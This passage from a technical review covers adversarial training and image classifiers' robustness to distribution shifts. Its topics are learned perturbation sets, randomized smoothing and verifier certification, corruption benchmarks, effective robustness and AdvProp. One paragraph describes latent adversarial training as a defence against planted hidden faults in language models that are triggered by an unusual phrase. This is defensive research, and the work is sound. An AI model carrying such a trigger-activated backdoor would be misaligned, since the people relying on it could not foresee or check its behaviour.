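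On photographs of celebrities, the search also had a small advantage without a deliberate shift. A smile detector was 90.2 percent accurate after standard training, 90.4 percent with random choice and 92.3 percent with the search. L∞ training gave 91.1 or 89.3 percent, depending on the budget. On three other facial attributes, the search again gave the highest accuracy, while L∞ training lowered accuracy at both budgets.

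The method works only if the fine part of the code is irrelevant to the label. Changing the colours does not affect whether someone is smiling, but it could turn blond hair brown, and a hair-colour classifier trained this way would then learn from wrong labels.

There is also a compromise between the average and the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes a method that minimizes the error t that a model stays within on a chosen share α of the conditions it may meet:

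minimize t such that Pr(error in a random condition ≤ t) ≥ α

Suppose a model has an error of 10 percent in nine equally likely weather conditions and 60 percent in a tenth. Worst-case training evaluates the model by its 60 percent error. With α = 0.9, the method ignores the worst tenth of conditions and uses the 10 percent error instead. This avoids sacrificing ordinary performance for one very unlikely condition, but the developer needs data from several conditions to estimate how the errors vary.

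### Certification against learned shifts

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is safe over the whole learned set. Wong and Kolter obtain a guarantee with randomized smoothing. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to the latent vector 10,000 times, classify each generated image and predict the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, the prediction cannot change for any latent vector shorter than

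σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3.19 and p = 0.9, for example, the certified radius is 3.19 × 1.28, or about 4.1. Because p is an estimate from samples, each certificate has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong.

At σ = 3.19, Wong and Kolter certified correct predictions for 39.4 percent of CIFAR10 test images at a radius of 3.9. They certified none at a radius of 10.2, which would cover three quarters of the real corruptions. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on the three new corruptions was 65.0 percent, compared with 68.1 percent for standard training. Obtaining a guarantee for a learned set can therefore reduce accuracy on shifts outside it. For the lighting task, they certified 12.4 percent of pixels at a radius that covers half of the lighting changes.

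Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace sampling with a logical proof. They join the generator and the classifier into one network whose input is the latent vector, then use a verifier to check whether the classifier assigns the correct label for every vector within the budget. Most verifiers handle networks made of straight-line pieces, but image generators usually end in a curved function such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

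Their verifier encloses the sigmoid curve between straight lines. If the label is correct everywhere in the enclosed region, it is also correct on the curve. If the verifier finds an error, it checks whether the real network makes the same error. Suppose the sigmoid's input lies between 0 and 4. At an input of 2, the straight line between the ends of the curve has a height of 0.74, but the curve has a height of 0.88, so an error that requires a height of 0.74 there is false. The verifier then replaces the line with shorter ones that fit the curve more closely near that point, and tries again. Because it refines the lines only near false errors, the problem stays small enough to solve.

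Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR10, with learned changes that included brightness, contrast, blur and fog. Classifiers trained on the learned shifts had significantly higher certified robustness to them than other classifiers. The thesis includes this work as a chapter and reports the average latent radius that the verifier could prove safe. These radii are hard to compare because the same radius can correspond to different amounts of fog for different images or generators.

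The proof covers only what the generator can produce. If the generator has never learned to produce heavy fog, a certified classifier may still fail in it. Wu and colleagues point out that a failed proof is still useful, because a person can look at the image that caused the error. The classifier needs work if that image is realistic, and the generator needs work if it isn't.

Verification researchers have adopted the problem as a benchmark, called dist-shift, in their annual competition. It is built on a learned shear, which slants the image. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list α,β-CROWN, CORA and Marabou among the tools that entered it. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

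### Language models

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. However, a language model first converts each word or part of a word into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change gradually. FreeLB and SMART, two training methods from 2019, perturb these embeddings by small, bounded amounts. FreeLB searches for perturbations that raise the loss, while SMART penalizes the model when a perturbation changes its output.

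Words with related meanings often have similar embeddings, so a model that is stable around "film" may also handle "movie" better. But most points near an embedding don't correspond to any word, and replacing one word with another is only a small part of how texts differ. The original evaluations of both methods mainly measured accuracy on standard language benchmarks. The tests by Yi and colleagues are more relevant to distribution shift because they used new kinds of text. In those tests, perturbing BERT's embeddings usually brought small gains.

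Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute. Casper and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a defence against failures that developers did not foresee. For example, a model may behave badly only in response to an unusual phrase that nobody thinks to test. Even without the phrase, a gradient search may find activations that produce the same behaviour, and training can then correct the model's response to them.

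Casper and colleagues tested the defence on hidden faults they had planted in models and on kinds of attack that were absent from training. It usually worked better than perturbing the inputs or embeddings. These tests support its use against unforeseen failures, but they are weaker evidence that it helps with natural shifts such as a new topic or dialect. The model may also be learning to resist some activations that no text can produce.

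### The need for examples of the shift

The main objection to learned perturbation sets is that they need examples of the shift, when the chief practical advantage of worst-case training is that it doesn't. A developer who already has snowy images could label and train on them directly. In Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment, direct training gave better results than the learned set except under attack.

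Robey and colleagues reply that the examples need not come from the deployment data. They can be unlabelled, show a milder shift, or come from another dataset. To test learning from a milder shift, they learned each condition from clear street-sign images and images at severity level 2, then tested at level 5. The competing methods had labels for the level 2 images, which Robey and colleagues' method did not use. In the heaviest haze, accuracy was 47.5 percent with standard training, 53.4 percent with PGD training and 70.1 percent with the learned set. The learned set also did best in snow, in rain and on signs that had lost their colour, by 8 to 11 points.

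Learned changes can also carry over to new objects. A generator that learned to change the background colour of MNIST digits raised accuracy on Japanese characters with a new background colour from 47.9 to 89.1 percent. One that learned to darken the signs in GTSRB raised accuracy on dark signs in CURE-TSR from 47.6 to 73.0 percent. PGD training on pixels slightly lowered accuracy in both cases.

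On snowy street signs, a generator that had learned snow from those signs raised accuracy from 52.0 to 74.5 percent. A generator that had learned it from ImageNet photographs with synthetic snow raised accuracy only to 62.2 percent, so a little more than half of the gain was lost in the transfer.

In each of these tests, the developer knew what kind of shift to expect. There is less evidence that a set learned from one kind of shift helps with another. The closest test is Wong and Kolter's three new corruptions. Accuracy on them rose from 68.1 to 89.9 percent, but each came from the same broad category as some of the training corruptions. Gaussian blur, for example, is similar to the four kinds of blur in the training data. A developer who trains a generator on snow and haze has no particular reason to expect it to help protect against a cracked lens.

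## Whether adversarial training helps against noise, blur and weather in images

Ordinary adversarial training needs no examples of the shift, so developers can use it even when they cannot foresee problems such as a cracked lens or fog. Researchers have tested it most often on synthetic corruptions. Yi and colleagues found an average gain of 13 to 16 points but a large loss in fog. Other experiments, mostly from 2019 to 2021, explain much of that pattern.

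### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 programmed corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
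- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 test corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. CIFAR10-C applies the same corruptions to images of 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a network handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. They supply four extra corruptions, one for each group.

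The simplest summary is accuracy averaged over every corruption and severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed another, the mean corruption error (mCE):

mCE = average over corruptions of (network's total error over five severities) / (baseline's total error over five severities)

The baseline is AlexNet, an older image classifier. A score of 100 percent means the network does as badly as AlexNet, and lower scores are better.

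Average accuracy and mCE can disagree. In a CIFAR10-C experiment in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77 to 81 percent but worsened mCE from 100 to 108, with the standard network as the baseline. mCE divides the error on each corruption by the baseline's error, which gives extra weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well. Under shot noise, adversarial training cut the error from 32 to 17 percent, a ratio of 0.53. Under changed brightness, it raised the error from 5 to 13 percent, a ratio of 2.55. The improvement on shot noise was about twice as large in percentage points, but the loss on brightness changed mCE more than three times as much.

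Benchmark results also depend on which corruptions are included. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that networks' robustness to one corruption often correlates with their robustness to another. A benchmark with three kinds of noise therefore counts much the same robustness three times.

Even the file format can change a result. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested a network on ImageNet photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise. The network was 57 percent accurate when they added the noise directly but 10 percent accurate on the published files, which also contain slight JPEG compression.

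### Noise and the nearest adversarial example

Ford and colleagues showed that errors in random noise and errors under attack are closely related. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, and lies at an L2 distance d from an image. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, since the rest moves the image parallel to it. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate μ is the probability that it exceeds d:

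μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For example, suppose a linear classifier makes errors on 1 percent of noisy copies of an image when σ is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away from the clean image. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The smallest adversarial perturbation is therefore about 24 times smaller than the noise.

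The formula also suggests that adversarial training should help against noise. If training doubled the distance to the boundary, from 0.23 to 0.46, the error rate in the same noise would fall from 1 in 100 to less than 2 in a million. Training against an attack can therefore help even if the attack's budget is far smaller than the noise.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that produced a 1 percent error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR10 and ImageNet fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained CIFAR10 network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than expected from its performance in noise.

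The formula predicts the rough size of the distance better than its exact value. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.08 to one ImageNet photograph, and the network mistook 0.1 percent of the noisy copies for a miniature poodle. From that error rate, the formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is 0.246 away from the photograph, and PGD found one 0.189 away. When PGD could aim for any wrong label, it found an error only 0.024 away.

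Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network is a clear exception. It was 78.2 percent accurate on images with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3), compared with 96.9 percent for a network with standard training. It had apparently learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes without making the network more stable in general.

Another result in the paper holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) from an error. No training method can therefore make most noisy images resistant to attacks larger than this distance without also reducing the error rate in noise. Neither this result nor the formula for flat boundaries applies to fog, because fog is not random noise around a clean image.

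### Why accuracy falls in fog

On CIFAR10-C, Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network did better than the standard one on every kind of noise and some kinds of blur. But it was less accurate than the standard network in the heaviest fog (44.2 percent against 76.6 percent) and under the most severe change in contrast (55.3 percent against 85.7 percent).

Yin and colleagues looked for an explanation in spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, like a gradual shift from light to dark, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next, like fine texture. The researchers subtracted clean images from corrupted ones and measured the frequencies in the difference. Noise was about equally strong at all frequencies, whereas photographs consist mostly of low ones. Many kinds of blur mainly affected high frequencies,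 while fog and contrast changes mainly affected low ones.

They then added one wave at a time to CIFAR10 images, each with an L2 norm of 4. The standard network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but increased them at the lowest. In another test, with random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

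The likely reason is that a network trained the standard way uses any pattern that predicts the label, including fine detail that people can barely see. Yin and colleagues trained one network on ImageNet photographs with all but the highest frequencies removed, and it still reached over 50 percent accuracy. A small perturbation can disrupt such faint detail. Adversarial training teaches the network to ignore it and rely on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog and low contrast weaken.

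A simple filter had a similar effect without any adversarial attacks. When Yin and colleagues removed high frequencies from images before passing them to the network, accuracy rose from 73 to 92 percent on pixelated images and from 57 to 88 percent on images blurred as if by frosted glass. Accuracy fell from 90 to 82 percent on images with fog and from 82 to 69 percent on images with altered contrast.

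Frequency explains the gains better than the losses. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent, so matching fog's frequencies was not enough to help. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the content of a photograph. The pattern may also differ for other models, since Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

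A model can become more resistant to noise without these losses. In tests by Yin and colleagues, models trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of ordinary image edits, averaged 86 percent accuracy on CIFAR10-C, with 95 percent in both fog and changed contrast. They had removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast edits to keep the comparison fair.

### How the budget changes the result

Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network came from security research, where a common L∞ budget for CIFAR10 is 8/255. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, argue that such budgets are too large for improving accuracy on corrupted images. They trained a smaller network at a range of budgets. Its average accuracy on CIFAR10-C was 74.6 percent with standard training, 82.7 percent at 1/255 and 73.8 percent at 8/255.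 Ford and colleagues' larger network gained almost 5 points at 8/255, so the budget at which the benefit disappears depends on the network.

The next table shows Kireev and colleagues' results for L2 budgets, in percent accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Standard training | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
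| Impulse noise | 51.5 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 79.7 | 75.0 |
| Frosted glass | 56.6 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| Motion blur | 79.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| Pixelation | 76.7 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.7 | 81.5 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Fog | 88.5 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
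| Contrast | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

The best average came at an L2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of what security researchers often use. Accuracy fell at larger budgets, as it had for Yi and colleagues. At 0.1, accuracy on clean images dropped from 95.1 to 93.6 percent. The network's confidence also matched its accuracy on corrupted images more closely, with the average gap falling from 16.6 to 10.5 points.

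Adversarial training did not help with fog, contrast or brightness at any perturbation budget. Even at 0.01, the smallest budget that Kireev and colleagues tried, accuracy under changed contrast dropped by 4 points. AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training that processes clean and perturbed images with separate normalization layers, lost almost no accuracy in fog but still lost accuracy under changed contrast.

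The average also makes the benefit look broader than it is. The three kinds of noise account for about two thirds of the gain at ε = 0.1, and the other twelve corruptions improved by less than 4 points on average.

All these corruptions are much larger than the budget that worked best, ε = 0.1. The smallest average change, from the mildest defocus blur, has an L2 size of 0.43, and the largest, from the strongest brightness change, has a size of 13. The worst-case guarantee therefore covers none of them, and the gains must come from a wider effect on the network, like the one that Ford and colleagues' formula predicts for noise. The size of a corruption alone doesn't determine how training affects accuracy. Fog and brightness changes are similar in size, but training at ε = 0.1 lowered accuracy by 11 points in fog and by about 1 point under changed brightness.

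Kireev and colleagues first chose their budgets using the test corruptions. When they used the four extra corruptions instead, they got the same budgets on CIFAR10. This is encouraging for a developer who has some corrupted images to tune on. But the extra corruptions come from the same four groups as the test ones, so the result is little help in choosing a budget for an entirely different shift.

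### Gaussian noise as a control

If adversarial training helps mainly by making networks resistant to noise, adding random noise to the training images might work as well and take less compute. Kireev and colleagues found that whether it works as well depends on how the noise is added. When they added noise of σ = 0.05 to every training image, accuracy on CIFAR10-C was 80.5 percent, about 3 points below L2 adversarial training.

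Random noise on thousands of pixels almost always has the same total length, here about 2.8, so the network adapted to that amount and did worse with either more noise or less. When Kireev and colleagues added stronger noise, with σ = 0.1, to only half of the images, accuracy rose to 85.0 percent, higher than with adversarial training.

That comparison favours noise training, because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. On the twelve corruptions that are not noise, both methods averaged about 84 percent, compared with 80 percent for standard training. Searching for harmful perturbations therefore gave no overall advantage over well-chosen random noise, though it achieved the same result with much smaller changes, of length 0.1 instead of about 5.5.

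Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, combined adversarial training with random noise. They trained a small generator network to turn Gaussian random numbers into noise that maximized the classifier's loss. The generator did not receive the image as input and processed each pixel separately, so it could change the distribution of the noise values but could not produce a spatial pattern. The total size of the noise was fixed. They trained the classifier on this noise while continuing to update the generator, and left half of each training batch clean.

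The generator's noise fooled a standard network on a typical ImageNet photograph at an L2 size of only 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. The table compares the percent accuracy of networks of the same design on ImageNet-C.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | 12 corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Adversarial, from security research | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
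| Generated noise | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.4 |

On corruptions other than noise, training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy by 4.8 points, and searching for the worst noise added only 0.6 more. Both methods left accuracy on clean photographs almost unchanged and lowered accuracy in fog by about 2 points. A version of the noise generator that could relate neighbouring pixels produced noise that looked more like flakes and did somewhat better in snow, which fits the view that the perturbation set should resemble the shift. AugMix, which doesn't search for worst cases, had the highest accuracy of these methods on corruptions other than noise.

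### Larger photographs and newer models

In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained network scored 10 points lower than one with standard training. A larger network from another security project also lost 10 points, and its accuracy in fog fell from 49.1 to 4.6 percent. Both were trained with perturbation budgets meant for resisting attacks. The smaller network was already about 15 points less accurate on clean photographs.

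Reducing the budget removes this harm but may not bring much benefit. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Kireev and colleagues' best L2 budget raised accuracy on corrupted photographs only from 47.5 to 48.4 percent, whereas Yi and colleagues had reported a gain of 21 points on ImageNet-C. On clean photographs, both groups' L2 networks were within half a point of the accuracy of standard training, so an excessive budget cannot explain the difference. The benefit of adversarial training is therefore much less certain for full-sized photographs than for CIFAR10.

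These are early results on networks that are small by current standards. In 2025, *Generalist++* improved only slightly on ordinary adversarial training, which suggests that the ordinary method is still a useful starting point on small images but does not settle the question for larger models.

Noise is still a weakness of some newer models. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, on the ImageNet-C corruptions. Only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered accuracy across versions of the network. The benchmark leaves out the highest severity because corruption at that level often hides the object. CLIP was not adversarially trained, and although such training might reduce its weakness to noise, this result doesn't show that it would.

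### Where an attack is a useful stand-in

For small images like those in CIFAR10, training on adversarial perturbations is a useful substitute for training on noise, pixelation, JPEG compression and several kinds of blur. An L2 budget of about 0.1 or an L∞ budget of about 1/255 is a sensible starting point. A developer who expects only noise or frosted glass can go up to an L2 budget of about 0.5. None of the tested budgets is suitable for fog or low contrast, for which varied image edits or a learned perturbation set are better choices.

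No perturbation budget has comparable support for full-sized photographs. Adding Gaussian noise to half of the training images is a better first choice there, since it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 10 points in Rusak and colleagues' tests and needs no attack. In both cases, withstanding the attack does not guarantee that a network will withstand these corruptions. Even the mildest defocus blur changes an image by more than an L2 distance of 0.1, so a network that withstands every perturbation of that size may still fail on the blur.

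## Whether adversarial training helps on newly collected images

ImageNet-C consists of existing photographs altered by a program, whereas new photographs differ from the training data in things like the rooms, camera angles and breeds of dog they show. Adversarial training with the perturbation sizes common in security research has helped little on new photographs and often lowers accuracy on them. It has helped on neighbouring video frames and drawings, and a variant called AdvProp has done better than the ordinary method.

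### Test sets of new images

Researchers have built several test sets that use ImageNet's labels but new images.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new photographs from a replication of ImageNet's test set |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of objects with randomized backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, with 113 classes in common with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 photographs from 200 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 network misclassified them |
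| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, sculptures and other renditions from 200 classes |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of ImageNet's classes |

Networks are less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test set. People are about equally accurate on both, so the new photographs are not simply harder to recognize. Even a network with 88 percent accuracy on the original set would be expected to lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2.

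### Effective robustness

A model that does better on ImageNet nearly always does better on other photographs too. If a new training method raises accuracy on ImageNetV2, the model may have become more robust, or it may just be a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness:

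ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on unshifted data)

Here β gives the accuracy on shifted data expected from a standard model with the same accuracy on unshifted data. To estimate it, they converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)) and fitted a straight line to the results of 78 standard models.

For example, suppose a network with standard training is 75 percent accurate on ImageNet, which is three correct answers for every error. If, according to the fitted line, this ratio is 0.6 times as high on the new photographs, the expected ratio is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is an accuracy of 1.8/2.8, or 64.3 percent. If the network is exactly 64.3 percent accurate on the new photographs, its effective robustness is zero, even though its accuracy fell by 10.7 points.

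Now suppose that the same network is only 60 percent accurate on ImageNet after adversarial training, or 1.5 correct answers per error. The expected ratio on the new photographs is 0.9, an accuracy of 47.4 percent. If the network reaches 51 percent, its effective robustness is 51 − 47.4 = 3.6 points. But standard training gave 64.3 percent on the same photographs, so adversarial training has lowered the accuracy the developer cares about by 13.3 points.

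Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, and here it is −13.3 points. They consider a method useful only if both measures are positive.

### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions, including natural shifts, synthetic corruptions and PGD attacks. The line through the standard models fitted almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, with an R² of 1.00, and had an R² of 0.95 on ObjectNet.

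The table shows some of the models. Figures are in percent, except effective robustness, which is in percentage points. The attack column gives the average accuracy over four PGD attacks with small budgets, up to 2/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2.

| Model and training | ImageNet | Under attack | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 21.2 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, L∞ budget 4/255 | 62.4 | about 60 | 0.53 |
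| ResNet-50, adversarial, L∞ budget 8/255 | 47.9 | 47.0 | 1.35 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 classes of images | 76.2 | 30.6 | 2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram images | 82.7 | 30.1 | 1.59 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2 | 26.8 | −0.23 |

Adversarial training at 4/255 nearly tripled ResNet-50's accuracy under attack but raised its effective robustness by only 1.3 points. It also lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy by 13.7 points. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 closely follows accuracy on ImageNet, so the network must have lost a similar amount on the new photographs.

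The pattern across models is similar. The next table shows how strongly robustness to attacks and to corruptions correlates with effective robustness under each natural shift. Taori and colleagues excluded the standard models from these correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to attacks | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
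|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Single video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Single video frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Worst of several neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Worst of several neighbouring frames, YTBB-Robust | 0.70 | 0.52 |

Ranking models by their resistance to adversarial attack would be almost no help in identifying which is most robust to the natural shift in the three collections of photographs.

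Training on a synthetic change may not help even when robustness to that change correlates positively with effective robustness on new images. Robustness to changed brightness had one of the highest correlations with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56 for the published ImageNet-C files. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, close to the −0.36 of a network trained in the same way without them.

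These results are strong evidence against using resistance to attack to judge how well a model will do on new photographs. They are weaker evidence against adversarial training in general, because most of the adversarially trained models came from security research and allowed large perturbations in training. Kireev and colleagues found that much smaller perturbations worked best for corrupted images.

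### More varied training data

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that improved robustness to several of the natural shifts, and the gains were small. The most accurate network in the study, which also trained on 300 million Google images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6.

More data did not always help. The ResNet-101 in the table was trained on the same Google collection and had slightly negative effective robustness. Some other models that were trained on 100 times as much data as ImageNet also showed no benefit. The number of images alone is therefore a poor predictor of effective robustness, and Taori and colleagues leave open why some collections help and others do not.

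### Video frames

Adversarial training did improve effective robustness in tests on neighbouring video frames. For each video, the researchers chose one frame and up to 20 nearby frames that people had judged similar to it. A model passes only if it classifies all of them correctly, so its score depends on the worst frame in each set, much as its score under attack depends on the worst perturbation within the budget.

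The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This is good evidence that stability under artificial perturbations carries over to small natural changes. However, although these models' predictions changed less from frame to frame, they were also less accurate on single frames. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks scored 8.5 points lower than the standard one on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points lower on YTBB-Robust.

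### Drawings and other renditions

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch differ from the training photographs much more than neighbouring video frames do, yet some adversarially trained models did well on them. One network, trained with PGD and with added layers that filter noise from its internal features, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R. It was also 5.7 points more accurate than the comparable network without these changes. The filtering layers may account for part of the gain.

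For comparison, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. The best result, 29.1 points, came from a model trained on extra data. That model may have had an unfair advantage, because large collections from the internet can include paintings and drawings.

These shifts are too large for the worst-case guarantee to explain the gains. Adversarial training more likely helps because it makes networks rely less on fine detail, as Yin and colleagues found with corruptions. A sketch keeps an object's shape but little of a photograph's texture, so a network that relies less on texture loses less accuracy. This benefit would not extend to ImageNetV2, where the new photographs have the same kinds of texture as the old ones.

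### Why results on ImageNet-A need care

Selecting ImageNet-A's photographs by ResNet-50's errors distorts comparisons between models. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5 percent. For more accurate networks, each additional point of accuracy on the corresponding ImageNet classes comes with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

A training method that slightly reduces a strong network's accuracy on ImageNet should therefore reduce its accuracy on ImageNet-A much more. Adversarial training often reduces ImageNet accuracy. Training EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized image classifier, only on PGD-perturbed images lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 81.7 to 78.2 percent. Variants of ResNet-50 itself start near chance on ImageNet-A, and Taori and colleagues found that no robustness method made much difference to their accuracy there.

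### AdvProp

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) reported the EfficientNet-B3 result in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They wanted to train on perturbed images without losing accuracy on clean ones, and they suspected that batch normalization caused the loss. This common layer subtracts a feature's average over a batch of images and divides by its standard deviation, on the assumption that all the images come from similar distributions.

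Mixing perturbed and clean images in a batch breaks that assumption. Suppose a feature averages 2 on clean images and 4 on perturbed ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 3, so the layer subtracts 3 from every image, which centres the clean images on −1 and the perturbed ones on +1. If the network keeps separate statistics, it subtracts 2 from the clean images and 4 from the perturbed ones, which centres both on zero.

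AdvProp, their method, trains on each batch as follows:

1. Perturb the clean images with PGD, using the normalization layers reserved for perturbed images.
2. Run the clean images through the main normalization layers and the perturbed images through the reserved ones. All other layers are shared.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, the developer discards the reserved layers and treats every new image as clean.

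The table compares EfficientNets of increasing size. The ImageNet-A columns show accuracy in percent as reported by Xie and colleagues, and the ImageNetV2 columns show effective robustness in points as measured by Taori and colleagues. Both the standard and AdvProp networks trained with AutoAugment's image edits.

| Network | ImageNet-A, standard | ImageNet-A, AdvProp | ImageNetV2, standard | ImageNetV2, AdvProp |
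|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 9.0 | 10.1 | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| B2 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| B3 | 17.9 | 18.0 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| B4 | 26.4 | 27.9 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| B5 | 29.4 | 34.4 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| B6 | 34.5 | 40.6 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| B7 | 37.7 | 44.7 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

With AdvProp, the three largest networks gained 5 to 7 points on ImageNet-A, and the smaller ones gained 1.5 points or less. AdvProp also raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet from 84.5 to 85.2 percent, and a gain on ImageNet normally brings a much larger gain on ImageNet-A.

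Better accuracy on ImageNet does not explain the whole improvement. Xie and colleagues also trained B7 on clean and perturbed images with shared statistics, as in the ordinary adversarial training used by Goodfellow and colleagues. That network reached 85.1 percent on ImageNet, almost the same as with AdvProp, but only 40.4 percent on ImageNet-A. Using separate statistics therefore added 4.3 points on ImageNet-A.

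On ImageNetV2, AdvProp changed effective robustness by between −0.4 and +0.6 points. B6's effective robustness there rose by 0.6 points, while its accuracy under attack rose from 34 to 51 percent. AdvProp did better on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions. One AdvProp model was 57.8 percent accurate on it, the highest of any model in Taori and colleagues' study trained without extra data, and had an effective robustness of 7.5 points. AdvProp also raised B7's accuracy from 21.8 to 26.6 percent on Stylized-ImageNet, a set of photographs altered to keep objects' shapes but remove their local texture. Both results fit the explanation that training on perturbed images makes networks rely more on shape.

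### What AdvProp changes

Besides keeping separate statistics, Xie and colleagues used stronger networks than earlier work and a smaller perturbation budget. Their budget was 4/255, while the earlier ImageNet experiments that always lost accuracy had used 16/255. With these two changes, ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images improved B7's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.6 points.

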